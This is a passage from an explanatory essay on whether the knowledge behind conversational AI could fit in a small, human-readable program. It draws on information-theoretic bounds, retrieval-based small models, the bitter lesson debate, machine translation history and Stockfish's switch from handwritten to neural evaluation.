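| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

They reached the best guesses as follows:

- For speech sounds, they allowed 15 bits for each of 50 sounds, enough to place it among the noises a person can hear.
- A word's form takes 16 bits if a learner can predict each sound from the three before it. They assumed that people predict better than this and allowed 10 bits for each of 40,000 words and idioms.
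- They treated a meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations, suggested that locating the region takes 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension, and they used 1.
- For frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The answers were right 76.6% of the time, which they took to mean that people distinguish about four levels, or 2 bits per word.
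- For syntax, they took 111 textbook sentences and counted the ways to group each one's words into a tree. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so choosing the right one takes 14 bits.

The lower bound for meanings assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! possible pairings, so choosing one takes 553,809 bits. Even on this assumption, meanings are the largest item.

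The total is about 1.5 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with about 6 million parameters could store it, and one with 7 billion parameters could store more than a thousand times as much. Storing the upper bound would take only 20 million parameters.

The estimate leaves out much of what a conversation requires. Mollica and Piantadosi did not count knowledge of which words are likely to occur together, what speakers imply without saying, how one sentence relates to the next, or how particular people talk. They had no way to measure some of these. The estimate also leaves out knowledge about the things words refer to. Someone can know the word "accordion" well enough to pick one out from other objects without knowing who makes accordions or what to do when a key sticks.

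A small total does not make this knowledge easy to write down. The total of 1.5 megabytes is roughly the size of the English Resource Grammar's source code in 2002, which people can read. But Mollica and Piantadosi wrote that there were "no viable accounts" of how people represent and learn word meanings, so a programmer with 300 bits available for "accordion" would still not know what to put in them.

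### Keeping the facts in a database

A small network can hold both a language and a good deal of reasoning, so developers could store facts elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy proposed this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suspects that networks rely too much on stored knowledge and that this holds them back, and he wants researchers to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. He also called what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection", and compared the text in its prompt to working memory. A model can answer questions about a book roughly right from training, but it will do much better with the relevant chapter in its prompt.

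In the interview passage quoted in Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, Karpathy predicted that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation. It would recognize when it needed a fact and look it up. In a 2024 post reproduced by Willison, he argued that developers need larger models before they can train capable small ones, because training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with knowledge and the larger models must first rewrite it into a better form.

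Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built small networks that look facts up. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model marks the facts in Wikipedia text and copies them into a database, with entries such as "Napoleon, date of birth: August 15, 1769".
2. During training, the network learns to write a query wherever a fact belongs. It gets no credit for predicting the answer, so it has little reason to memorize it.
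3. In use, the network stops at such a point, sends the query to the database, and continues writing with the answer in front of it.

They tested how many claims in the networks' biographies a trusted source supported, and how often the networks could fill in a missing fact.

| Model | Parameters | Supported claims | Missing facts filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
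| Trained to look facts up | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% |

The database more than doubled the share of the network's claims that were supported, bringing it close to that of a network 18 times the size. About two-thirds of the smaller network's claims still lacked support. The comparison with the Llama models isn't quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues trained their networks only on Wikipedia. The first two rows can be compared fairly, since both networks learned from the same text.

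The database has 54.6 million entries, about a quarter more than the number of lines in the Linux kernel. At perhaps 50 characters each, the entries take up 2.7 gigabytes, compared with less than 0.8 gigabytes for the network at 16 bits per parameter. Moving the facts into the database made the network smaller, but the facts still take up most of the space. A person can now read and correct them one at a time, and Zhao and colleagues could remove a fact from the system by deleting its entry, without further training.

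A language model compiled these entries, which outnumber those Cyc accumulated in nearly forty years. This supports the idea that a faster author would have eased Cyc's problems, but the entries are much simpler than Cyc's rules. Each one gives a single value for a single property of a named thing. That format can't express "a full suitcase has no room" or most of what one would need to know to explain why somebody's brother went quiet at dinner.

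Ordinary text can hold more kinds of knowledge than the database. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a 355-million-parameter network, giving it four Wikipedia articles at a time. It filled in 75.8% of missing facts, compared with 58.7% for a network of the same size that used the database. But the biographies it wrote were less accurate, and they observed that small models often struggle to use retrieved text and can be distracted by irrelevant parts of it.

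A small core also has to detect when it needs to look something up. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system in which a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters does the reasoning and an external store supplies the facts. Its developers rejected a design in which the model would answer from memory first and consult the store only when unsure, because small models are "unreliable judges of their own knowledge boundaries". The system instead supplies stored material for every factual question. *KARLA* (2026) addresses the more common case of an organization that wants a language model to answer from its existing database. Some earlier methods suit only small databases, because the model has to process every entry for each question.

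These systems show that the storage argument sets a minimum size for a system but doesn't rule out a readable one. Arbitrary facts take a certain number of bits wherever they are stored, so a system that answers questions on any subject without outside help can't be small. The facts can still be kept in a database that a clerk could correct, and the need for storage alone doesn't justify putting them in a neural network.

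The core is harder to make readable. At 2 bits per parameter, Karpathy's billion-parameter model could store 2 billion bits, about 160 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for English. Nobody has shown how much of that capacity the core would need without the facts, or whether its contents could be written as plain code. The model would also have about 30 million times as many parameters as the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand.

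## What theory proves about small programs that predict well

Whatever a language model learns besides facts might still fit into a small program. A few theorems limit how small a good predictor can be, but each rests on assumptions, some of which fit conversation badly.

### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that receives the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg put no limit on the predictor's running time, memory or number of mistakes before that point.

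As with strings, the complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest program. The theorem concerns any predictor p that learns every sequence of complexity up to n:

K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor and generate the sequence that always contradicts it:

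```python
def contradict(predict):
    bits = []
    while True:
        bit = 1 - predict(bits)
        bits.append(bit)
        yield bit
```

2. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the complexity of its sequence is at most K(p) + c.
3. The predictor gets every bit of the sequence wrong and so never learns it. If it learns everything of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. Hence K(p) + c > n.

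Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The contradicting sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is an easy pattern to continue. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the contradicting program can compute the predictor's probabilities and always output the less likely bit.

The bound is almost exact. Legg described a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. It waits for output from as many programs as will keep producing output forever. No algorithm can compute this number for every n, so Legg wrote it into the predictor. For n = 1,000, the number takes about 1,021 bits. The rest of the predictor is a fixed piece of code.

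### Why the theorem doesn't settle the case of conversation

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. Legg's example is a long random string followed by 0s forever. If the string records a million coin tosses, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats a block, however long and random the block is, because it can copy the block from what it has already seen.

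Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough to reach the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches what it has seen, and uses the first of these in a fixed order to predict the next bit. Only sequences that take longer to generate can require a long predictor. People produce conversation in real time, so there is no reason to think conversation is one of these sequences.

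The short predictor is too slow to use in practice. After 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. A theorem that applied to chatbots would have to limit both the predictor's computing time and the time needed to compute the sequence, and Legg expected this to make the analysis much harder. He also showed that once n passes roughly 1,000, a formal system cannot prove, for any particular predictor, that it learns every sequence up to complexity n. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

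The theorem is also about the worst case. It guarantees that every small predictor fails on some sequence, such as one built to defeat it, but people don't choose their words to make a particular program's predictions wrong.

### What a learner must keep from examples it saw once

Legg's predictors can observe a sequence for any length of time, but a real learning program gets a limited sample. When frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, many kinds of example appear exactly once in that sample. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated how much ignoring these examples increases a learner's error.

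In his simplest setting, there are N kinds of example, and each kind has a label, as species of bird have names. The program receives n labelled examples. It often can't guess the label of one kind from the others, and it doesn't know how common any particular kind is. Feldman proved that

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in the sample.

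For 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind. With two possible labels, a model that guesses on these kinds gets half of them wrong, which adds

4,250 × 0.47 / 50,000 ≈ 4 percentage points

to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%. The program can't save space by keeping only the single examples that matter. One sighting doesn't reveal whether a kind makes up one case in 50,000 and will probably come up again, or one in a billion and almost certainly won't. To do as well as possible, the program has to keep both.

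This loss of accuracy depends on many kinds having a frequency near 1/n. Feldman showed that forgetting the single examples barely reduces accuracy if every kind is either common enough to appear many times or so rare that it will hardly ever recur. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found that real image collections do contain examples whose loss reduces accuracy. When they removed the examples whose labels a network had memorized, the network became significantly less accurate.

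A label may be only one bit, so Feldman's result alone doesn't show that a model must be large. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, found tasks in which a model has to store nearly everything about the examples that are the only ones of their kind in its training data. One is a simplified version of predicting text. Each of N sources has its own random string of d bits. A training example consists of a source's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. In the test, the model gets a source's name and another beginning of its string, and has to predict the next bit.

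Their proof treats the model as a message. Alice sees the training data and writes the model, and Bob has to answer the test question using only what she wrote. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob will need, so she has to pass on almost all of them. If there are as many examples as sources, all sources are equally common, and the strings contain no errors, the model's size in bits is at least about

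0.37n × (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε/0.37))

The first factor is the number of single examples, and the second is their average length. In the third, ε is how far the model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error, and h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). For 10,000 sources with strings of 1,000 bits, the formula gives:

| Error above the lowest achievable | Minimum size of the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 million bits |
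| 1 percentage point | 1.28 million bits |
| 5 percentage points | 0.29 million bits |

The requirement is strict only for models close to the best possible. Some of what these models store is useless. If random errors flip one bit in 20, a near-optimal model has to store roughly half a million bits that record only where the errors fell in its sample, because Alice can't tell an error from a correct bit.

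The bound applies to every kind of model, including a list of rules or a page of Python. A model can satisfy it and still be easy to read. For example, a nearest-neighbour program stores its training data and answers by finding the most similar example, and a person could easily look through that data.

Whether the bound applies to language depends on how independent the sources are. Brown and colleagues assumed that nothing about one string helps to predict another, which they call "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images". Knowing the plural of one noun helps a lot to predict the plurals of others, but knowing the year one museum opened helps very little to predict when the next one did. So the theorem fits grammar and conversational skill much less well than it fits the arbitrary part of language, where the space needed to store facts already limits compression.

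More data can also remove the problem. With about N log N examples, or some 92,000 for 10,000 sources, it becomes unlikely that any source has only one example. Brown and colleagues also describe a task of sorting examples into groups using a few relevant features among many irrelevant ones. A learning program with few examples must produce a model whose size grows in proportion to the number of features, while one with plenty of data can produce a model whose size grows only with the logarithm of that number. More data helps less with language because, by Heaps' law, larger collections of text keep introducing new words.

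### Epiplexity, or structure under a time limit

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes computing time into account. They called it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from the two-part code but admits only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data X, and E stands for the average over the data one might receive. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to anyone with that much computing time.

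Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times has little of either. The time limit matters for the output of a cryptographic generator. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer with realistic computing time and no key, the output has nearly as much entropy as coin tosses and almost no epiplexity.

A theorem that ordinary text has high epiplexity would strongly support the claim that language resists compression, but the proven result is much weaker. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then some data has an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of its length. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40. Any stronger claim about epiplexity rests on measurement.

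To measure epiplexity, researchers trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, records of chess games, and small greyscale images, with the same compute limit for each. Text had the most epiplexity, then chess, then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

They also used published scaling laws to extrapolate to larger collections. With no limit on computation, the estimate for D tokens is

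β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly a network's loss falls as it trains on more data. Putting their constants into this formula, and converting the results to bits, gives the following for a trillion tokens of each kind.

| Data | Epiplexity, in billions of bits | Entropy, in billions of bits | Epiplexity as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
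| Images, pixel by pixel | 5 | 3,330 | 0.2% |
| Images, coded as visual tokens | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Video, coded as visual tokens | 7.5 | 1,660 | 0.4% |

The estimate for text is about 11 gigabytes, or six to seven times the size of the Linux kernel's source code. It is probably too high, because this method typically gives estimates several times larger than a more rigorous one does. The ranking is more reliable, since it agrees with the smaller experiments.

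Even an exact measurement of this kind would not be a lower limit on all programs. Finzi and colleagues could not search every possible program, so they searched neural networks and reported the best they found. Their experiment with a cellular automaton shows how misleading that can be. The automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Its whole rule is an eight-bit table, with one bit giving a cell's next value for each combination of its own value and its two neighbours'.

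The networks had to predict the row 64 steps later. Those that predicted it directly absorbed more and more information with more computation, apparently by learning the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when those patterns collide. Other networks wrote out every fourth row along the way. These did worse at first, but beyond a certain amount of computation they suddenly did much better and had a far shorter description, probably because they had learned the rule itself.

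A large learned model therefore doesn't prove that no short program exists. Finzi and colleagues doubt that natural data will often behave like this at realistic levels of computation. They accept that a short program that simulates basic physics might in principle produce all human text, but it would need more computation than anyone could ever have.

### Counting the training code and the data instead

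In one sense, every language model has a short description. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a network in 200 lines of code. Running the same training code on the same text, in the same order and with the same random numbers, should produce the same parameters, so one could call the training code a compact program and the text its input.

This moves the size into the data and usually increases it. By the table's estimates, writing down a trillion tokens of text takes about 2.75 trillion bits, even with an excellent predictor. That is roughly 340 gigabytes, or 30 times as much as the structure a network extracts from them. For networks with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Requential Coding* that a code reproducing the exact training data was longer than the list of parameters at 32 bits each.

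AlphaZero avoids this problem because it generates its own training games. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and nobody has a short program that would reproduce it.

Most of those 340 gigabytes are accidents of wording that a model doesn't need. Qiu and colleagues found a way to avoid paying for them. They use a teacher network, which trains on real text, and a student network, of which the sender and the receiver hold identical copies:

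1. The student generates many candidate batches of text, using random numbers that both sides share.
2. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a typical sample of the teacher's writing.
3. The sender transmits only the position of that batch in the list. The receiver regenerates it, and both copies of the student train on it.

When the student already writes like the teacher, almost any batch works, so the message is very short. The receiver gets the trained student without seeing the teacher or the real text. This method used between a hundredth and a tenth as many bits per token as sending real data. When developers balance a language model's size against its training data in the usual way, the total is about 1 bit per parameter.

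The number of parameters was a poor guide to how much information a model contained. Among networks that reached the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions, even with about a hundred times as many parameters, because they learned more from each example. This weakens any argument that conversation must be complex because the models that converse are huge. But a billion-parameter model still takes 125 megabytes at 1 bit per parameter, which is far too large for a compact program.

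The description isn't readable either, because it is a list of positions that can't be interpreted until a computer replays the whole training run. Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without sending any models this way, since the number of attempts needed to find each batch can grow exponentially with the length of the message. The calculated length is an overestimate in one respect, because it includes things the student learned early and later forgot.

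### When many different models do equally well

For some prediction tasks, theory gives reasons to expect a small program to predict well. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues study the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. They argue that if this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 1% of all the models under consideration perform well, and that 1,000 of the models are simple and are spread among the others like a random sample. The chance that at least one simple model performs well is

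1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If only one model in a billion performs well, the chance drops to about one in a million.

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues connect large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes depend partly on chance, complicated models tend to fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts who notice this problem switch to simpler types of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. In a well-known example, Rudin's group used criminal records from Florida to find a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret.

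Text is also noisy, with about 97% of its information unpredictable by the estimates above, so noise alone can't guarantee a simple model. The amount of data also matters. With records of several thousand people, an analyst can't tell whether a rule that applies to five of them is real. In a trillion tokens, a pattern that occurs once in ten million tokens appears 100,000 times, which is more than enough to detect it and make up for the length of its description. Larger language models keep improving as they learn such patterns, whereas predictions of arrests stop improving after a few rules.

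In a table of criminal records, somebody has already reduced a person's history to a few meaningful columns, such as the number of earlier offences. Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is about structured data of this kind. But a program that reads a conversation has to work out the equivalent of those columns itself, such as what "it" refers to and whether the user has changed the subject.

Conversation favours small programs in one respect, because a person asking for advice will accept many different answers, while a language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the exact words somebody wrote. A program could therefore predict text much worse than the best models and still converse well. Theorems about near-optimal prediction don't apply to such a program, and Brown and colleagues' minimum size falls quickly as the allowed error increases. The program would still have to give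 a suitable answer, and a small Rashomon set for predicting words is little evidence of how many programs can do that.

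## The bitter lesson and the proposal to let models write plain code

Even if a readable program that converses well exists, somebody has to find it. Until recently, people did this by studying a task, working out what experts know about it and writing that knowledge down. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, thinks the history of AI shows that this approach loses in the long run. A newer proposal draws on much of his reasoning but would use language models to search for readable code.

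### Sutton's argument from computing power

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, relies on four cases:

- In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by exploiting human knowledge. Success came about 20 years later than in chess, from large-scale search combined with learning from self-play.
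- In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features perform much better.

He attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and programs that can use it outperform the rest.

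Suppose a program full of expert knowledge plays as well as a plain search program that has ten times the computing power. If the price of computation halves every two years, the search program catches up in about 6.6 years (2 × log₂ 10) without any new ideas. Sutton adds that the two approaches compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make general methods harder to use.

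He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents. Instead, they should build in only the methods that can discover that complexity, namely search and learning.

Sutton therefore expects one part of an intelligent system, the core architecture, to be very small. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he can imagine it taking about "five pages of code". That is perhaps 250 lines, slightly more than Karpathy's *microgpt*. As with *microgpt*, the code would not include anything the agent had learned.

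Four successes picked in hindsight are limited evidence because they don't show how often general methods failed. They also come from tasks whose requirements nobody could write down exactly, such as judging a chess position or recognizing a spoken word. Cook says in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* that logic is often still the better choice where the requirements can be written down. Sorting a list and deciding who qualifies for a benefit are such tasks.

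### Where the human knowledge went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the winning programs contain plenty of human ingenuity in less obvious places. Convolutional networks, Sutton's example from vision, can recognize an object anywhere in an image because people designed them that way. Learning to do this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, the training procedure and the labels on the training images. Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand".

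One of Brooks's examples is a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recover an object's true color from the pixels. Brooks thinks designers might as well build that ability in. He also doubted that researchers could afford ever more computation. Developers have kept scaling up since then, helped by much larger budgets.

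Brooks's examples differ greatly in how much code they need. The rule that an object stays the same when it moves across the image takes a few lines and applies to every object, whereas a description of every object would be very long. A commenter on his post pointed out that designers have to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

Sutton is not convinced that language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success, although their developers have improved them largely by adding computation. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding experience afterwards. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started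 with human knowledge, but that in practice they became attached to it and lost out.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, agrees about the human knowledge but draws the opposite conclusion. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but somebody has to write each text, so a system that models human knowledge will always depend on people. Rogers compares today's careful selection of training text to the old practice of writing patterns, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing it. Because of Zipf's law, almost any large sample covers the common cases, but nobody knows which rare ones it misses.

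Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, objects to Sutton's alternative because of the computation it would require, which is also Sutton's own concern. Learning everything from scratch would repeat work that evolution and human culture have already done. The three disagree about where a system's knowledge should come from, but none suggests that a programmer could write it down in a few pages.

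### Machine translation

Sutton mentions language only briefly. Machine translation is a good test of his argument because developers replaced rules with statistics, then statistics with neural networks, and measured the quality of the results.

Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in 1954. Their compact program used six grammar rules and 250 words to translate more than 60 Russian sentences that its developers had chosen. Companies such as SYSTRAN spent the following decades extending dictionaries and rules to cover ordinary text.

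In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began building Candide, which learned to translate from the French and English records of the Canadian parliament. Its simplest component was a table with the probability that a given English word corresponds to a given French one. With 42,005 English words, an extra entry for French words that have no English counterpart, and 58,016 French words, the number of possible entries was

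42,006 × 58,016 = 2,437,020,096

In 1993, a US government research agency compared the two approaches on French texts. Judges scored the English translations from 0 to 1 on how natural they sounded and how much of the meaning they preserved.

| Translator | Fluency | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN, mainly rules | 0.540 | 0.743 |
| Candide, mainly statistics | 0.580 | 0.670 |
| Human | 0.833 | 0.840 |

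Candide wrote slightly better English, but SYSTRAN was more faithful to the original. Statistical systems overtook SYSTRAN's decades of hand-written rules only later, when more text and computing power became available, as Sutton's argument would predict. In 2007 Google replaced SYSTRAN with its own statistical system for most languages. That year its researchers described a table of 300 billion word sequences, compiled from about two trillion words, that helped such systems choose natural wording.

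Google switched to neural networks in 2016. Human raters scored translations of isolated, fairly simple sentences from 0 to 6.

| Languages | Statistical system | Neural network | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 88% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 59% |

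The code also shrank from 500,000 lines to about 500, according to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. Those 500 lines depend on TensorFlow, a very large software library, so the comparison overstates the reduction. But the learned part was compact too, at about 278 million parameters for English and French. The table of word sequences had roughly a thousand times as many entries.

In this case, the system became smaller but harder to read. The old statistical system's size had never been the main obstacle to understanding it. When it chose a strange phrase, an engineer could look up the entries responsible and delete them, but the network has no such entries.

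### Constructability

In 2024 Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed a way to search on a large scale and still end up with something readable. They call it constructability. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each mistake. In constructability, a language model edits source code instead:

1. Developers start with a plain program that does part of the task, which a model may have written.
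2. They run the program on tests or in a simulation and look for failures.
3. A language model writes a change to fix a failure and submits it as a pull request, a proposed edit that others can inspect before it enters the program.
4. Automatic tests, other models and human reviewers check both that the change works and that the code remains clear.
5. The developers accept or reject the change and move on to the next failure. From time to time, a model reorganizes the code to keep it manageable.

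Gédéon and Segerie would allow small neural networks for narrow steps at first, though preferably as few as possible. They see no conflict with the bitter lesson, which they read as requiring search and computation but not neural networks. A language model that tries thousands of edits and keeps the ones that pass uses both search and computation.

This answers Sutton's claim about computation better than his claim about complexity. If the contents of minds are endlessly complex, a search for code that takes less computation will still produce an endless program. Gédéon and Segerie respond by estimating that somebody who learned one concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, the figure they give for Apple's macOS.

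Such a program would be more than twice as long as the Linux kernel, so it would not be compact. The estimate also leaves out interactions between concepts, like those between the rules of expert systems. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, though good organization would reduce the number of pairs that anyone had to check.

Gédéon and Segerie call their main uncertainty "non-connectionism scalability". A connectionist system consists of many simple, similar units connected to one another, as in a neural network or a brain. The two ask whether general, human-like performance requires such a system, or whether separate parts with understandable jobs would be enough. They suggest two tests, beating AlphaZero at Go and matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and acknowledge that people never wrote plain code that mastered Go. To support their view, they mention researchers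 who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Some of what a network learns can evidently be separated from the rest, but teaching a concept to a grandmaster is easier than coding it, because the grandmaster already understands chess.

### A prototype that recognizes daisies

They tried a first version on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The task was to tell one class, mostly daisies, from everything else. In their program, one small network recognized petals, another recognized the disk in the middle, and a third combined the two to recognize a flower head, with 85% accuracy. A further step combined the parts to classify the whole picture.

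The complete program was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the ordinary way, so it made three times as many mistakes. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the test images showed the flower.

The prototype was also much less automatic than the proposal. A large existing network, Segment Anything, cut the photographs into pieces. Language models were supposed to sort the pieces into petals, disks and so on, but they were too unreliable, so the researchers sorted them by hand. The detectors were still neural networks. The experiment tested whether a task can be divided into parts with known purposes, which proved possible but made the system considerably less accurate.

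Another result is more worrying for the proposal. Gédéon and Segerie asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a general description of how features combine into objects, adding whatever each new training image required. It produced sensible chains, such as safety warnings and a construction company's name implying a sign, which in turn implied a temporary fence. But the description grew in proportion to the number of images, so it achieved no compression as measured by the two-part code. They hoped that reorganizing the description regularly would shorten it, but had not shown this.

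One reader of the proposal asked for a demonstration with text instead, perhaps by rebuilding one of the small models that write children's stories. That would be a much better test of whether constructability could work for conversation, because images of one flower contain nothing like pronouns, changes of subject or facts about museums.

### What happened to Stockfish

Gédéon and Segerie's best evidence that plain code can keep improving without growing is Stockfish, a free chess engine. Its search tries out sequences of moves, and its evaluation scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020, people wrote the evaluation by hand, using concepts such as king safety.

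They counted the lines of code from version 1.0 to version 10 and found that the total stayed at around 14,000. Over the same versions, Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose from 2,748 to 3,528. For a difference of 780 points, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−780/400)) ≈ 98.9%

of the available points. So the claim of a gain above 700 points at roughly constant length holds on these figures. At 14,000 lines, the program was also short enough for a small team to read, and it played far better than any person.

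Two features of chess made this possible. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play tens of thousands of games against each other, so they can discard a rule that adds length without adding strength. Search also makes many rules unnecessary. An engine doesn't need a rule about trapped knights if it can search a few moves ahead and find that the knight will be captured. This works because the rules of chess determine exactly which positions can follow, whereas nobody has comparable rules for predicting how a stranger will react to a remark. Stockfish also fits the bitter lesson rather well, since it got much of its strength from search.

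Neural networks replaced Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020 that users could switch to a network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish's developers put its average progress between 2016 and 2021 at about 80 points a year, so the first network added roughly a year's worth of progress. It took up about 21 megabytes, nearly 40 times as much space as 14,000 lines of code.

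The developers kept the old evaluation for the next five releases without improving it, in case it could help the network or the search, but it never did. By the summer of 2023, Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in pieces that speed mattered more than accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as "probably the best of its class", but deleting it removed about a quarter of the code and weakened Stockfish by only about 2 rating points in three tests of 100,000 games each. Version 16.1, the first release without it, had a second, faster network for those one-sided positions.

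According to the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the handwritten evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. That difference gives the weaker side an expected score of 19%. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers kept improving the network after they stopped improving the code. No experiment has ruled out that handwritten evaluations would have kept getting better, since hardly anyone had a reason to keep working on them.

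Stockfish supports both sides of the argument about compact programs. It shows that plain code can reach superhuman strength in a narrow task. But its developers, who had built an excellent readable component, switched to a learned one that performed better, a difference they could measure precisely. The old version is still enough for people who only need superhuman chess, so the case for a network depends on the value of the last 250 Elo points.

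Human design has not disappeared from Stockfish either. To make its evaluations more accurate, contributors gave the network in version 18, released in 2026, information about which pieces are under threat. The new training process can use more than 100 billion positions scored by another engine's network. Brooks could cite the threat information as evidence that human design still matters, while Sutton could cite the amount of training data as evidence for relying on scale.

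The engine's moves were not easy to follow either, even for people who could read the old code. One participant in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* was surprised that anybody had thought the handwritten version played like a human. Each rule had a clear meaning, but a move could depend on millions of positions that the search had examined.

### Does the difficulty come from networks or from the world?

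Plain code is appealing partly because people believe neural networks are hard to read due to what they are made of. Writers on AI risk often complain of "giant inscrutable matrices", the tables of parameters that make up a network, and conclude that researchers should have built AI from something else.

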